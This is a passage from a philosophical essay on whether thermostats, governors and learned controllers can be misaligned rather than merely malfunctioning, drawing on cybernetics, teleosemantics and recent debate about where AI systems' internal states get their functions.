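In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor doubts that the 1943 definitions identify purposes at all. He points out that the definition of behaviour covers a still object if other things are moving around it. He also complains that the 1943 paper never defines "correlation". In ordinary usage, two things are correlated if they stand in some mutual relationship, so a stone that rolls into a ditch is correlated with the ditch.

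"Correlation" also fits thermostats badly. A torpedo's goal involves another object, the ship, which can send out signals, whereas a thermostat's goal is a temperature, such as 20°C, which is not an object and can't send signals. Including thermostats means counting holding a quantity at a value as a kind of goal, even though the device keeps switching on and off and never reaches a final condition.

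Malapi-Nelson reports another of Taylor's examples, a torpedo that a ship pulls by a rope attached to the torpedo's nose. The torpedo will eventually hit the ship, and the rope will correct its course if a wave pushes it aside, so it seems to qualify as teleological. The classification excludes it because its energy comes through the rope, which makes its behaviour passive. But this exclusion depends entirely on the source of the energy. The torpedo's path alone may look much the same whether it is seeking the ship or being dragged to it.

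Much of the disagreement concerns the phrase "may be interpreted". With enough imagination, an observer can interpret almost anything as directed to a goal. Rosenblueth and colleagues anticipate this objection and reply that the purpose of a voluntary act is a physiological fact, not an arbitrary interpretation. When people decide to drink, they select the purpose, and the right muscles contract without separate commands. This may show that human beings have purposes, but it does not explain how to identify a torpedo's purpose. They concede that their definition is "relatively vague, and hence operationally largely meaningless", but keep the concept because they find it useful.

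"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" tries to use feedback to make the concept of purpose more precise. It defines feedback as control by an error, the difference between the object's present state and "the final state interpreted as the purpose". An observer must already know the goal to measure this error, so the problem of interpretation remains.

Rosenblueth and Wiener (1950), in *Purposeful and Non-Purposeful Behavior*, answered Taylor in the same journal. They complained that he objected to nearly everything in their earlier paper, and according to Malapi-Nelson they dismissed some of his points as merely verbal. Their best-known argument, which *The Engineering of Purpose* quotes, is about a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. They ask what important difference it would make to an analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical senses and controls guided it instead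 of a human driver.

It would make very little difference to predicting the car's path. But the example gives the car's purpose at the outset, and Taylor was asking how an observer could discover it. In a rejoinder the same year, he accepted that the reply had clarified their position, but still thought that nobody could identify the goal of an inanimate process without tacitly bringing in human purposes. He found it plausible that one could choose any state that actually results and call it the goal.

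Experiments with the car give a better answer than the example alone. An observer could replace the man with a moving dummy and repeatedly stop it. If the car stops two metres behind the dummy every time, its goal was not to run the dummy down. If the observer moves the dummy's coat to a post and the car goes to the post, the car was following the coat. These results would rule out two possible goals without the observer having to ask what anyone intended.

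Such experiments do not fully answer Taylor, however, because experimenters can repeat them on variables inside the device. If someone holds a candle under the hallway sensor, the heater stays off while the hallway gets colder. Strictly speaking, then, the system controls the bending of a metal strip, not the temperature of the hallway. But a candle would have the same effect on a sound thermostat in a well-chosen room. If the goal is always the bending of the metal, even that thermostat has a goal that its designer did not care about for its own sake, and every thermostat is misaligned.

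A defender of the cybernetic view has to say that the relevant goal is the air temperature the device maintains under ordinary conditions. Taylor is partly right, because human interests explain why people ask about air temperature, but those interests don't determine the answer. A householder who wants 20°C and a visitor who doesn't care how warm the room is will both find that the drifted thermostat maintains 23°C. So the observer has not read the mismatch with the designer's wishes into the device.

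### What counts as feedback

Wimsatt (1970), in *Some Problems with the Concept of ‘Feedback’*, observed that critics had attacked the closed-box method and the word "teleological", but that both sides of the debate had accepted the concept of feedback on more or less intuitive grounds. The concept is still contentious. Holme (2021), in *The watershed of feedbacks*, describes some researchers who readily point out feedback loops and others who think every system has feedback.

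Taylor had offered a paraphrase that avoids mentioning a goal. An object is under the control of negative feedback, he suggested, when the effects of its behaviour act back on it indirectly to oppose whatever it is doing. An observer could apply this without knowing the goal. The trouble is that it seems to apply to an unheated house. If T is the temperature indoors, T₀ the temperature outdoors and τ the time constant of the house, then

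dT/dt = −(T − T₀)/τ

One can read this equation as a loop. A warmer house loses heat faster, and the loss of heat makes it cooler. The bracket even looks like an error, with the outdoor temperature as the set point. Maxwell's moderator obeys an equation of the same form when the driving power and the load are equal:

dv/dt = −(F/M)(v − V)

The equations therefore do not show that one describes a regulator and the other a house going cold. If the definition of feedback mentions a goal, someone has to identify the goal before classifying a process as feedback. If it does not, many ordinary physical processes seem to involve feedback, and on the cybernetic view they would all have purposes.

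### A ball in a bowl

A ball in a bowl is the simplest example of this difficulty. After a push, it rolls back towards the bottom, overshoots, and eventually settles there. For small distances x from the bottom,

m d²x/dt² = −kx − c dx/dt

where m is the ball's effective mass, k depends mainly on how sharply the bowl curves, and c is the friction. A motor that pushed a trolley back towards a mark with a force of kx would produce the same motion. If returning to one state is enough for a purpose, then the ball has the purpose of being at the bottom. If someone puts the bowl on the wrong shelf, the ball will be misaligned. An account of misalignment that leads to this conclusion has proved too much.

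The 1943 classification excludes the ball at the first step because its energy comes from the push, which makes its behaviour passive. But this criterion also excludes some feedback devices. A thermostat's wall unit controls the heater's energy, which stays outside the unit, just as the wind's energy stays outside the soaring bird. Watt's governor controls the steam's energy in a similar way. Both count as active if we treat the heater or the engine as part of the object. The float valve in a cistern remains doubtful even under this wider definition of the object, since the incoming water lifts the float.

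The criterion also does not exclude the stuck thermostat. Its heating system supplies plenty of energy, and the room settles at 30°C. If someone opens a window for an hour and then closes it, the room returns to 30°C. An observer who saw only this might conclude that 30°C was the system's goal, although its loop is open.

Another possible test is to apply a steady disturbance. A ball under a constant sideways push comes to rest away from the bottom of the bowl, and the room with the stuck thermostat gets warmer when the weather does, whereas a working thermostat keeps the room within its temperature band. The test is useful, but the difference is partly one of degree, since Watt's governor also lets the engine slow a little under a heavier load, and a ball in a very sharply curved bowl hardly moves.

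Resistance to disturbance is not enough to show that feedback is present. The control theorist Bill Powers gives an extreme example in a message in the mailing-list archive *CSG 9110* (1991), where the goal is to keep a knot over a mark. A person can do this by watching the knot and correcting its position, but driving a nail through the knot also works, with "no control needed". The nail may resist a steady pull better than many feedback devices do.

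A better criterion is that feedback involves signals. *A Recapitulation of the Theory with a Forecast of Several Extensions*, an account of how cybernetics developed, describes the problem as one of signals in closed paths, in which information goes round the circuit and energy considerations do not matter. If a technician cuts the wire that carries the signal from a thermostat's separate sensor to the heater's switch, the sensor will still respond to the air and the heater will still be able to produce heat, but the temperature will no longer control the heater. The bowl has no corresponding wire, because the ball's position determines the force on it directly, through the slope beneath it. The same is true of the nail and the unheated house.

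This criterion correctly implies that the stuck thermostat has no goal, because its signal path is broken, even though the room still settles at one temperature. Maxwell's moderator is a borderline case, because the ball that responds to the speed also supplies the friction that slows the clockwork. It may be more like a ball in a bowl than like Jenkin's governor. A few borderline cases are tolerable, since engineers also disagree about where regulation begins.

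However, an observer can apply the criterion only by looking inside the device or interfering with its parts. The 1943 paper deliberately left out internal structure, and the objection defeats this part of its method. The account of misalignment is mostly unaffected, because an engineer can open a thermostat and trace its wires without finding, or looking for, a represented goal.

One can accept that thermostats differ from balls in bowls and still deny that thermostats have purposes. Taylor mentioned in his rejoinder that a 1914 paper described many regulating processes of this kind and called them only "auto-adjustment". In those terms, the drifted thermostat adjusts itself to 23°C and has no purpose. The descriptions with and without a purpose imply the same room temperature and the same repair.

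Taylor's account of purpose requires a desire and a belief, although either may be tacit. For example, a man whose chair collapses under him believed that it would hold him, even if he had never thought about the chair. Taylor credited Perry's 1917 paper with examining almost the same thesis as the cyberneticians'. In *Purpose as Tendency and Adaptation*, Perry had provisionally defined purpose as the determination of an action by its agreement with the agent's expectation. A ball in a bowl expects nothing, but whether anything in a thermostat could count as even a very simple expectation depends on what it takes for one thing to represent another.

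## The view that misalignment requires a represented goal

In Taylor's account of purpose, desires and beliefs are about things. Philosophers call a state that is about something a representation. A representation can stand for a condition that does not hold, as when a map shows a bridge that has since collapsed.

A stricter view of misalignment holds that only a system that represents what it pursues can pursue the wrong thing. Suppose that two archers each put an arrow in a neighbour's target. One aimed at the correct target with a bow that pulls to the left, and the other aimed at the neighbour's. Only the second archer was pursuing the wrong thing.

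The cybernetic account cannot distinguish malfunction from misalignment in a thermostat, because it takes the goal to be whatever state the loop restores. On this account, a thermostat that settles at 23°C has reached its goal, whatever its dial shows. If the thermostat also represents a goal, there are three states to compare: the one its designers wanted, the one it represents as its goal, and the one it brings about. It is misaligned if its represented goal differs from what its designers wanted. If it merely fails to reach the goal it represents, it has malfunctioned.

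Shea's *Representation and Agency*, a 2026 summary of a paper on AI agents, distinguishes outcome-directedness, which depends only on behaviour, from goal-directedness, which depends on real internal representations. On the view considered here, a device must be goal-directed to be misaligned. It is not obvious whether a thermostat is. *Folk-Psychological Explanations* illustrates the structure of belief and desire with a thermostat that "wants" the room to be warmer, "thinks" that closing the switch will bring this about, and closes it. The quotation marks are sensible, but some part of the thermostat might still function a little like a belief or a desire.

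### Dretske's thermostat

In a 1988 book, the philosopher Fred Dretske used a thermostat to explain how a piece of metal could represent something. As the air cools, a strip of two metals bends until it closes a switch, which lights the furnace. The manufacturer made the strip part of the switch because the strip's shape indicates the temperature. According to Dretske, this gives the strip the function of indicating the temperature, and that function makes it a representation.

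Dretske's theory belongs to teleosemantics, the family of theories according to which what a state represents depends on its function or the function of the systems that use it. Most of these theories hold, as the etiological theory does, that a thing's function comes from its history.

Dretske's account of representation appeals to function to explain how error is possible. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content*, Dretske holds that a state R indicates a condition C only if, under certain background conditions, C is certain to obtain whenever R occurs. A ringing doorbell indicates that someone is at the door, but it would stop doing so if squirrels started ringing doorbells. Since a representation can be wrong but nothing can indicate a condition falsely, indication alone cannot be representation.

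The drifted thermostat's strip takes the 17°C shape when the air is at 20°C. On Dretske's theory, the strip misrepresents the temperature because it still has the function of taking that shape only at 17°C. If a shape instead represented whatever temperature caused it, this shape would now represent 20°C and the strip would never be wrong.

The philosopher Gerard O'Brien objects that Dretske has picked the wrong relation between the strip and the air. The air temperature causes changes in the strip, but the strip's curvature also systematically mirrors the temperature, and O'Brien argues that this mirroring explains how the strip controls the furnace. A strip that warmed up without changing shape would be useless in a switch despite being causally sensitive to the air, whereas one whose curvature merely correlated with the temperature would still run the furnace properly. O'Brien concludes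 that the example supports a theory on which representations resemble what they represent.

The useless strip shows that a manufacturer needs more than a causal connection, but the correlated strip is a less convincing example. If clockwork bent the strip on a schedule that happened to match the room's temperature, the furnace would run properly only until someone opened a window and let in cold air. The causal connection explains why the curvature reliably matches the air temperature.

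Resemblance also cannot explain what is wrong with the drifted strip. Warmer air still bends it further, so the order of its shapes still matches the order of temperatures. Saying that it reads 3°C low requires a rule about which shape should go with which temperature. Dan Ryder's *Teleosemantics and Swampman* combines resemblance with function. On this view, a model aeroplane represents a type of aircraft because it is supposed to share the aircraft's structure, whereas a rock that happened to have the same structure would represent nothing. O'Brien may therefore be right about how the strip controls the furnace, but a theory of error still needs something like Dretske's functions.

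Other versions of teleosemantics focus more on how a system uses a state than on what causes it. Papineau's *Teleosemantics* (2016) gives the general formula that if a "consumer" whose purpose is to achieve an end E responds to a state R with behaviour B, then R represents the condition C under which B will bring about E. For example, when a vervet monkey gives the eagle call, other monkeys look up, which helps them survive if there is an eagle. The call therefore means "eagle", even if passing clouds prompt most of the calls.

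Papineau has biological purposes in mind, but the formula fits a thermostat well. R is the closed switch, B is heating, and E is a room at 20°C. Heating brings the room to 20°C only if the room is colder than that, so the closed switch represents that the room is too cold. In the drifted thermostat, the switch closes when the room is actually at 22.5°C. Heating then takes the room further from 20°C, so the closed switch falsely represents that the room is too cold.

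### A false reading without a broken part

The drifted strip is defective, but misrepresentation doesn't always involve a malfunction. If it did, a theory of representation would add little to the view that misalignment is a kind of malfunction. John Haugeland argued that biological theories of meaning mistakenly treat every misrepresentation as a malfunction. Toribio (2008), in *Normativity*, examines his example of an insect-eating bird in a region where most yellow butterflies are poisonous and most others are not. The species has evolved to avoid yellow butterflies, so a healthy bird rejects even a rare harmless one. According to Haugeland, biology gives no grounds for saying that the bird mistook it for a poisonous one, because the bird's response can only mean whatever normally elicits it, which is yellow.

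Toribio replies that the bird did make a mistake. Its response to yellow is part of finding food, so the response can be judged by whether it succeeds at that task. Here it failed, although no part of the bird malfunctioned. Toribio compares this to falling on the front steps because an optical illusion made twelve steps look like ten. A fall caused by arthritis would involve malfunction without misrepresentation, and a fall caused by sudden double vision would involve both.

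Thermostats can go wrong in the same three ways. A candle under a working thermostat makes the strip misrepresent the room's temperature, though nothing is broken. In the stuck thermostat, the strip correctly registers 30°C but the fused switch doesn't respond, so the thermostat malfunctions without misrepresenting the temperature. The drifted thermostat both malfunctions and misrepresents the temperature.

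Toribio reserves the term "cognitive error" for mistakes that someone should have avoided. A trained logician who knows that London is larger than Paris and that Paris is larger than St. Louis has no excuse for asserting that St. Louis is larger than London. One can ask the logician for reasons and find the flaw in them. Toribio thinks that teleosemantics can account for the bird's kind of mistake but not for the logician's. A thermostat cannot give reasons, so it could never be misaligned if misalignment required an error of this kind. Under the working definition, however, any system that steers to an unwanted state is misaligned, whether or not it should have known better.

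### The strip and the set point

A thermostat with a candle under it reads the wrong temperature, but its goal, so far as it has one, is still to keep the room at 20°C. It isn't misaligned, because misalignment would require something like a wrong desire and the thermostat has only something like a false belief.

Elizabeth Anscombe's example of a shopping list, which Toribio recounts, illustrates the difference. A shopper fills a basket from a list while a detective follows, writing down each item, and the two lists end up identical. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the detective has made a mistake and should correct the list, but if the shopper's list doesn't match, the shopper should normally change what is in the basket. Philosophers call the detective's list descriptive and the shopper's directive.

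The strip is like the detective's list, since if its shape doesn't match the air temperature, the strip is wrong. The set point is like the shopper's list, since if the room is at 17°C and the set point is 20°C, the remedy is to heat the room. Misalignment is like a shopper faithfully following a list on which someone wrote salt when the household needed sugar.

Papineau's account of desire suggests what a set point represents. On this account, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy summarises it, a desire is satisfied by the effect that it is the desire's biological purpose to produce. This purpose can be narrow. Papineau says that a desire for water has served its purpose once water is in the body, even if a bad stomach prevents the water from doing any good. By analogy, a set point has served its purpose when the room is at 20°C, even if the householder has a fever and still feels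 cold.

The thermostat's set point is the position of a contact, which the dial moves. On a functional theory, the length of the rod on Watt's governor can represent a goal just as well, because operators change it to choose a speed. The hanging weight in Jenkin's governor serves a similar function. Represented goals are therefore fairly common on this theory, but not everything that stays in place has one. A ball in a bowl has no part whose function is to specify where it should be. A nail through a knot has a function, but no mechanism acts on the difference between the nail's position and the knot's.

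A system with represented goals may not have a single aim. If a heater set to 22°C and an air conditioner set to 18°C share a room, at 20°C both run continuously, each counteracting the other. Shea argues that an account of agency based on internal representations must also require coherence, since a system whose goals undermine one another may achieve none of them. Each machine has a clear goal, but attributing either goal to the pair would be arbitrary. A thermostat with one set point avoids this problem.

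### Why a goal fixed by design cannot diverge

So far the view seems to allow thermostats to be misaligned, but there is an argument that it makes misalignment impossible in engineered devices.

1. A device is misaligned only if it represents a goal other than the state its designers wanted.
2. A set point represents the state that it is the set point's function to bring about.
3. The design alone determines that function.
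4. A set point therefore represents the state that the design specifies.
5. If the designers wanted what they specified, the represented goal is the one they wanted, and the device is not misaligned.

The drifted thermostat illustrates the argument. The dial position marked 20 is designed to keep the room at 20°C. The sensor's drift does not change that function, just as a broken switch is still for switching. The set point therefore still means 20°C, and the thermostat fails to reach its own goal when it holds the room at 23°C. The cybernetic account called the thermostat misaligned because it took 23°C to be its goal. On this view, the thermostat has the right goal but a false reading, which is a malfunction.

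The same reasoning applies to the Jenkin governor with a worn rubbing surface. Its weight is there to set a speed of 100, so the governor misses its goal when it settles at 101.25. Even the stuck thermostat still has the goal of 20°C, although on the cybernetic account it has no goal because its loop is broken.

The argument is strong for faults in the sensor but weaker for faults in the set point. Suppose a thermostat's dial has slipped on its shaft, so that the pointer shows 20°C while the contact sits at the position for 23°C. The strip reads correctly and the room stays at 23°C. The device misses its goal if the dial represents that goal (20°C), but reaches it if the contact does (23°C). The second interpretation has some support, because the heater responds to the contact and not to the number on the dial.

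The thermostat with an altered bit in its memory is a clearer example. Under the designer's code, the pattern now in its memory means 22, not 20. The designer chose what each pattern would represent, but an accident determined which pattern was in the memory. The thermostat therefore reaches the goal it represents when it holds 22°C. Similarly, if a smudge turns a 3 into an 8 on a shopping list, a shopper who buys eight lemons has followed the list.

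A defender of the argument can reply that the stored number also has the function of matching what the user entered, and it fails to do so. That is true, but it shows only that the memory has malfunctioned. The malfunction causes the device to represent the wrong goal, so a device can malfunction and be misaligned at the same time.

The argument therefore depends on its third premise and on the condition in its last step. A represented goal can diverge from the designers' wishes only if something besides the specification helps determine the aim or its content. An accident can do this, as with the altered bit. Three less accidental candidates are an aim the designer had but did not specify, the user's choice of setting, and learning inside the device.

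### The designer's further aim

The designer of the hallway system specified 20°C at the sensor but wanted warm bedrooms. If the specification fixes what the set point represents, the system's goal is a hallway at 20°C. The system reaches this goal, but it is not what the designer wanted, so the system is misaligned. The argument above does not apply, because the designer wanted more than the specified temperature at the sensor.

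But if a designer's intentions give a set point its function, it is unclear why the intention to control the hallway temperature should count and the intention to warm the bedrooms should not. If the intention to warm the bedrooms does count, the set point represents the bedrooms being at 20°C, and the system has the right goal but is failing to reach it.

Papineau's account of specific functions favours the narrower reading. A heart pumps to circulate oxygen and ultimately to keep an animal alive, but its specific function is only to pump, because a heart that pumps is performing its function even if the lungs supply no oxygen. Similarly, it seems that a set point is performing its function if the air at the sensor is at 20°C, and that positioning the sensor is the function of another component.

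However, teleosemantics has often needed the broader reading. Some ocean bacteria are harmed by oxygen and contain tiny magnets that guide them down towards oxygen-free sediment. An experimenter with a bar magnet can lead them up to their deaths. This looks like a mistake if the magnets' function is to indicate oxygen-free sediment, but not if it is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske, who made the example famous, thought the facts about the bacteria did not settle which function the magnets had.

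Paul Pietroski's imaginary case of the kimu, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy also describes, is closer to the hallway example. The kimu are colour-blind creatures until a mutation lets some of them detect red. They enjoy the sight, so every morning they climb a hill to see something red, such as the sunrise. This happens to keep them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn, and the mutation spreads for that reason alone. On Millikan's theory, the state that sends them uphill represents a place free of snorf, because leading them to such places is what made the state useful. Pietroski thinks it represents red, since the kimu would eagerly go to a red flag even if someone planted it among the snorf.

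On Pietroski's reading, the kimu at the flag have found what they were after, although it will kill them. On Millikan's, they were after safety and were misinformed. The hallway system can be described in the same two ways, since its designer's interest in the bedrooms corresponds to the advantage of avoiding snorf, and the air at the sensor corresponds to the colour red.

Millikan's defenders say a desire for safety makes better sense of the climb. Critics such as Karen Neander reply that sciences of perception need to attribute representations of visible features before representations of hidden benefits. The narrower reading is probably better for the hallway system, which has access to the bedrooms only through the hallway air. Cooling the bedrooms without affecting the hallway would change nothing in the system. On that reading, the hallway thermostat can count as misaligned, but this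 verdict depends on a choice about how far its content extends beyond the sensor.

### The user's dial setting

The householder, not the designer, usually chooses a thermostat's set point, by turning the dial. Millikan's theory of derived functions explains how this can give the device a goal that was not in its design.

One of Millikan's examples is the chameleon. Selection gave the mechanism that arranges its pigments a relational function, which is to make the skin match whatever the animal is sitting on. When the chameleon sits on a particular brown branch, the mechanism therefore has the more specific function of making the skin brown. The resulting colour pattern has the derived function of hiding the chameleon on that branch, even if no chameleon has ever had exactly that pattern before.

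A thermostat's general job is to keep the room at whatever temperature the dial shows. When a householder turns the dial to 20°C, the thermostat's specific job becomes keeping this room at 20°C. If a child then turns the dial to 28°C, its specific job becomes keeping the room at 28°C. Nothing has malfunctioned, and the represented goal is one the designer never considered.

This shows that the design specification alone does not determine the goal, but it produces less misalignment than one might expect. The designer wanted the thermostat to follow the dial, and it does. The goal diverges from the designer's wishes only if the designer also had views about the setting. For example, a landlord who installs thermostats to save fuel may want no room above 21°C, and a thermostat set to 28°C then pursues a temperature the landlord did not want.

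Derived functions also complicate the remedy of turning the drifted thermostat's dial down to 17°C. If the dial's markings determine the set point's content, the set point now means 17°C. The thermostat misses this goal by 3°C and so gives the owner the temperature they want. If the owner's intention determines the content, the set point means 20°C and the thermostat succeeds. A guest who read the dial would be misinformed, which suggests that the markings keep their public meaning, but the owner in effect uses "17" to mean 20°C.

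Papineau discusses false beliefs that lead to success by luck, such as a monkey's belief that there is water in a stream. The stream has dried up, but the monkey finds a pool on the way and drinks from it. Papineau says that the belief has still not performed its specific function. The owner's warm room is different because it did not depend on luck, since the owner knew about the error and used it.

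### A thermostat that learns

The designer's further aim and the user's setting don't give the device a goal independent of everybody's intentions. Dretske thought that natural systems could have such goals, or at least the representations they require. *The Nature of Consciousness* summarises his division of representational systems into three types. Maps and codes have no natural connection with what they represent. Gauges are causally connected to what they represent, but people still give them their functions. Natural systems have indicator functions of their own. A thermostat's strip belongs with the gauges, so it represents the temperature only because people gave it that function.

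A state can acquire a function through learning, without anyone assigning it. An animal's brain contains many states that indicate things. If one of them happens to trigger a movement that brings food, conditioning strengthens the connection between the state and the movement. The state then causes the movement because of what it indicates, and Dretske says that learning has recruited it. The manufacturer likewise recruited the metal strip because of what it indicates.

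A hypothetical heating controller has sensors in the hallway and the bedrooms but no factory setting. It tries different combinations of sensor and threshold and keeps the one under which the family presses a complaint button least often. In October the family leaves the bedroom doors open, so the whole upper floor is equally warm. The controller settles on the hallway sensor and a threshold of 20°C, and an installer then switches the learning off. In December the family closes the doors and the bedrooms fall to 15°C.

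The controller now behaves exactly like the hallway thermostat, but nobody chose the hallway or the 20°C. If learning can confer functions, the threshold's function is to keep the hallway at 20°C, because doing so prevented complaints in October. The represented goal then differs from what the designers wanted and doesn't come from any specification. This makes the controller the best candidate so far for a device with a wrong goal of its own.

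One difficulty is that October's trials do not determine what the controller learned to represent. With the doors open, the hallway sensor indicated the bedrooms' temperature as reliably as the hallway's. Perhaps learning recruited the sensor to indicate the bedrooms' temperature. If so, the sensor is giving a false reading in December, and the controller's goal was right all along.

Dretske once proposed a solution to this kind of problem. A creature that can keep learning new ways to detect something represents the thing itself rather than any particular sign of it, because there is no fixed list of signs that the state could represent instead. If the installer had left the learning on, the family's complaints in December would have led the controller to try the bedroom sensors. Its target would then look more like comfortable bedrooms than a warm hallway. But Barry Loewer pointed out that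 conditioning ends at death, which closes the list of signs. Switching off the controller's learning does the same. Dretske later dropped learning as a condition for having content at all, though he still required it for content that explains behaviour.

The other difficulty is that the designers built the learning procedure to find settings that keep the family comfortable. By Millikan's reasoning, whatever the procedure produces has the derived function of keeping the family comfortable. The learned threshold fails to do so in December, so it has failed at its job, in line with the original argument about every engineered device. Anyone who rejects this conclusion has to hold that the history of trials gives the threshold a function of its own, which can conflict with the one it derives from the designers. Nothing seems to prevent an item from having both. On a theory that recognises both,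 the threshold performs its learned function but fails to perform its derived one.

A device might also contain a standard of correctness in its mechanisms for correcting itself. *autonomy as taking responsibility for reference maintenance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, observes that such mechanisms work to keep a system's states referring to the same thing, and that this stable referent defines what it means for the system to be broken, even if nobody explicitly intended this. A thermostat that regularly compared its strip with a second sensor and corrected any difference would treat a 3°C drift as an error. The ordinary drifted thermostat has no such mechanism, so the standard by which its reading is wrong lies outside it.

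### Training history or human intention

Philosophers now disagree about the same point in AI systems, whose internal states come from training rather than from a design drawing. Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever discuss a program that rejects a mortgage application from a woman named Lucie. If its output means that Lucie is a bad risk, the output can be false, and philosophers need a theory of what gives it that meaning. Cappelen and Dever favour externalism, the view that facts outside a system help determine what its states mean. These facts can include the system's history and its relations to the people who build and use it, so externalism alone does not settle which should prevail when they conflict.

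Several philosophers, including Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière, hold that training gives internal states the function of representing something by selecting them because they carry information about it. Iwan Williams argues against this in *Doing without etiological functions in AI metasemantics*, a paper on the programme of the European Society for Philosophy and Psychology's July 2026 conference (ESPP 2026). He thinks the relevant functions come from human intentions.

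A system has what Williams calls a deployment function to do X if people design, deploy or use it to do X. A chatbot that people deploy to answer factual questions has the deployment function of answering them, even if its training task was to predict the next piece of text. A component has the function of doing F if doing F contributes to the system's deployment function.

A component can have a function even if the engineers do not know it exists. This answers an objection by Hurshman, who argued that engineers cannot give functions to parts of a network they do not understand. Williams's example is Roman marine concrete, which is durable because its minerals form tiny plates that resist fracture. The Romans did not know about these plates, but they wanted concrete that would survive in seawater, and the minerals have the function of forming plates because the plates help the concrete survive.

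The same reasoning would give a function to the axle grease that keeps a Jenkin governor steady. Simpler intention-based theories could not do this, but Williams's theory needs only the mechanics' intention that the governor run steadily.

Williams claims an advantage over theories based on training history. Researchers who study a model's internal states usually want to know how those states contribute to the tasks people now use the model for. Training may have stabilised different roles, which Williams considers less relevant.

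This is a serious problem for the view that misalignment requires a represented goal. If a component's content comes from what people want the system to do, a component that steers towards something else has malfunctioned rather than represented a different goal. Williams also says that components malfunction when they fail to make their contribution. The argument about design-fixed goals therefore applies again, with the deployers' intentions in place of the drawing. In December, the learning controller's hallway threshold would be only a defective means of warming the bedrooms.

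Williams also lists predicting a model's failures among the researchers' aims. Someone who wants to predict what the controller will do in December needs to know which sensor the October trials favoured. Knowing that the family wants warm bedrooms doesn't help, so the roles that training stabilised are the relevant ones for prediction. The two kinds of function may be useful for different questions, but only the kind that comes from training allows a system's represented goal to differ from everything its makers and users intended.

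Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground ‘Grounding’*, criticizes the appeal to training history. The paper argues that teleosemantics became credible as an account of organisms that evolution selected for functions such as feeding and fleeing. It loses its force for systems selected for using language adequately, the paper argues, because a state can improve a program's text without tracking anything beyond text. This objection applies less to the heating controller, because a cold family complains whatever the sensors register.

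Even if AI systems have representations, those representations may not be directive. In another paper, listed on the PhilPeople page *Iwan Williams*, Williams compares two kinds of internal state in language models with five properties that philosophers associate with intentions. Williams finds that the states resemble human intentions in many respects but differ in important ways.

### The accidental car

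A device's functions depend on facts outside its present state, whether they come from selection, training or human intention. Dretske accepted that two physically identical devices can therefore differ in function, and gave the example of a whirlwind that assembles a molecule-for-molecule duplicate of his Toyota Tercel. The needle on the duplicate's fuel gauge moves as the tank empties, but nobody installed the gauge to show the fuel level. According to Dretske, the gauge therefore lacks that function and does not represent the level, so if the needle sticks, the gauge has not malfunctioned or misrepresented the level.

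The car is meant to make a stranger case, the philosopher Donald Davidson's Swampman, easier to accept. Lightning in a swamp produces an exact duplicate of Davidson. The duplicate has no history of evolution or learning, so teleosemantics implies that its thoughts are not about anything. Ryder reports that this was the main reason his colleagues gave for rejecting the theory. He thinks they should accept the implication, and suggests that we can still assign Swampman's states a "pragmatic" content by seeing which parts of the world they happen to fit.

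Suppose the whirlwind produces a duplicate of the drifted thermostat, including the number 20 on its dial, and the duplicate holds an empty cabin at 23°C. The original thermostat aims at 20°C and misses, but there is no reason to say this of the duplicate. One could equally say that it aims at 23°C and has an odd mark on its dial. Ryder makes a similar point about Swampman, whose internal model could be an accurate model of this world or a very inaccurate model of some other one. Pragmatic content doesn't settle the question, because a state's pragmatic content is whatever the state fits best, which would make the duplicate right about 23°C by stipulation.

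The duplicate can therefore be neither misaligned nor defective on this view. Yet it would respond to an open door exactly as the original does, and someone predicting tomorrow's cabin temperature could ignore the difference between them. If a hiker moves in and starts using the dial to choose the temperature, the duplicate acquires a function, at least on a theory like Williams's. It then has a goal of 20°C and misses it by 3°C, although nothing inside it has changed.

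## Whose aim sets the standard

The hiker who starts using the dial gives the duplicate thermostat a function, but that function can be correctly described in several ways: switching a heater, keeping the air around the thermostat at 20°C, or keeping the hiker comfortable. In a one-room cabin, a thermostat that does one of these usually does all three. In a house with a badly placed sensor, it may do the first two and still leave the occupant uncomfortable. The four views of misalignment disagree first about which description to use.

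| What the thermostat is for | Stuck | Drifted | Hallway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing and opening a switch as the strip bends | Fails | Succeeds | Succeeds |
| Holding the air at the sensor at 20°C | Fails | Fails | Succeeds |
| Holding the house at 20°C | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| Keeping the occupants comfortable | Fails | Depends on the occupants | Fails |

The hallway thermostat changes from a success to a failure halfway down its column, although the strip, wiring and temperatures are the same in every row. A wider description can sometimes be easier to satisfy. An elderly couple may be happiest at 23°C, so the drifted thermostat could keep them comfortable even though it doesn't hold the temperature at 20°C. Similarly, the overtuned governor responds to each change of speed exactly as its drawing requires but fails to keep the engine steady, and a miller may not mind if the flour still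 comes out well.

Someone who says the hallway heating system malfunctions judges it by the temperature of the house. An engineer who blames the plan judges the equipment by the temperature at the sensor and the plan by the temperature of the house. On the cybernetic view, the device's goal concerns the temperature at the sensor, the designer's goal concerns the temperature in the bedrooms, and the mismatch is misalignment. On the representational view, the verdict depends on whether the set point is about the hallway or the bedrooms. All four verdicts fit the same temperature readings, so more readings will not decide between them.

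Distinguishing the wall unit from the heating system helps only a little, because one can still describe the whole system as either holding its sensor at 20°C or heating the bedrooms.

### The lowest level of description

Philosophers of biology have the same difficulty with natural selection. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives Karen Neander's example of an antelope gene that alters the shape of haemoglobin. The altered haemoglobin takes up more oxygen, so the antelope can live on higher ground, where the summer pasture is richer. Better-fed antelopes survive and reproduce more. Each of these effects helped to spread the gene, so on the etiological theory the function of the altered haemoglobin could be to take up oxygen, to let the antelope reach richer pasture or to improve its nutrition.

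According to Floridi and colleagues, Neander answers that a part should be judged by the lowest applicable description of what selection favoured it for. On this view, the function of the altered haemoglobin is to take up oxygen, so it does not malfunction if a rockslide cuts the antelope off from the pasture.

This rule gives sensible results for the parts of a thermostat. The drifted sensor fails because it no longer takes the right shape at each temperature, which is its job, and the fused switch fails because it can't disconnect the heater. In the hallway system every part passes, including the bracket, whose job is to hold the sensor where the plan puts it. This result matches the technician's finding that nothing needs replacing.

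The lowest applicable description is less helpful for judging the system as a whole. If a heating system's lowest description is that it turns a heater on and off, the system with the drifted thermostat works properly. If the description has to mention 20°C, someone must still specify where in the house it should be 20°C. The bedrooms are cold because of how the parts relate to the house, and no part has the job of getting that relation right.

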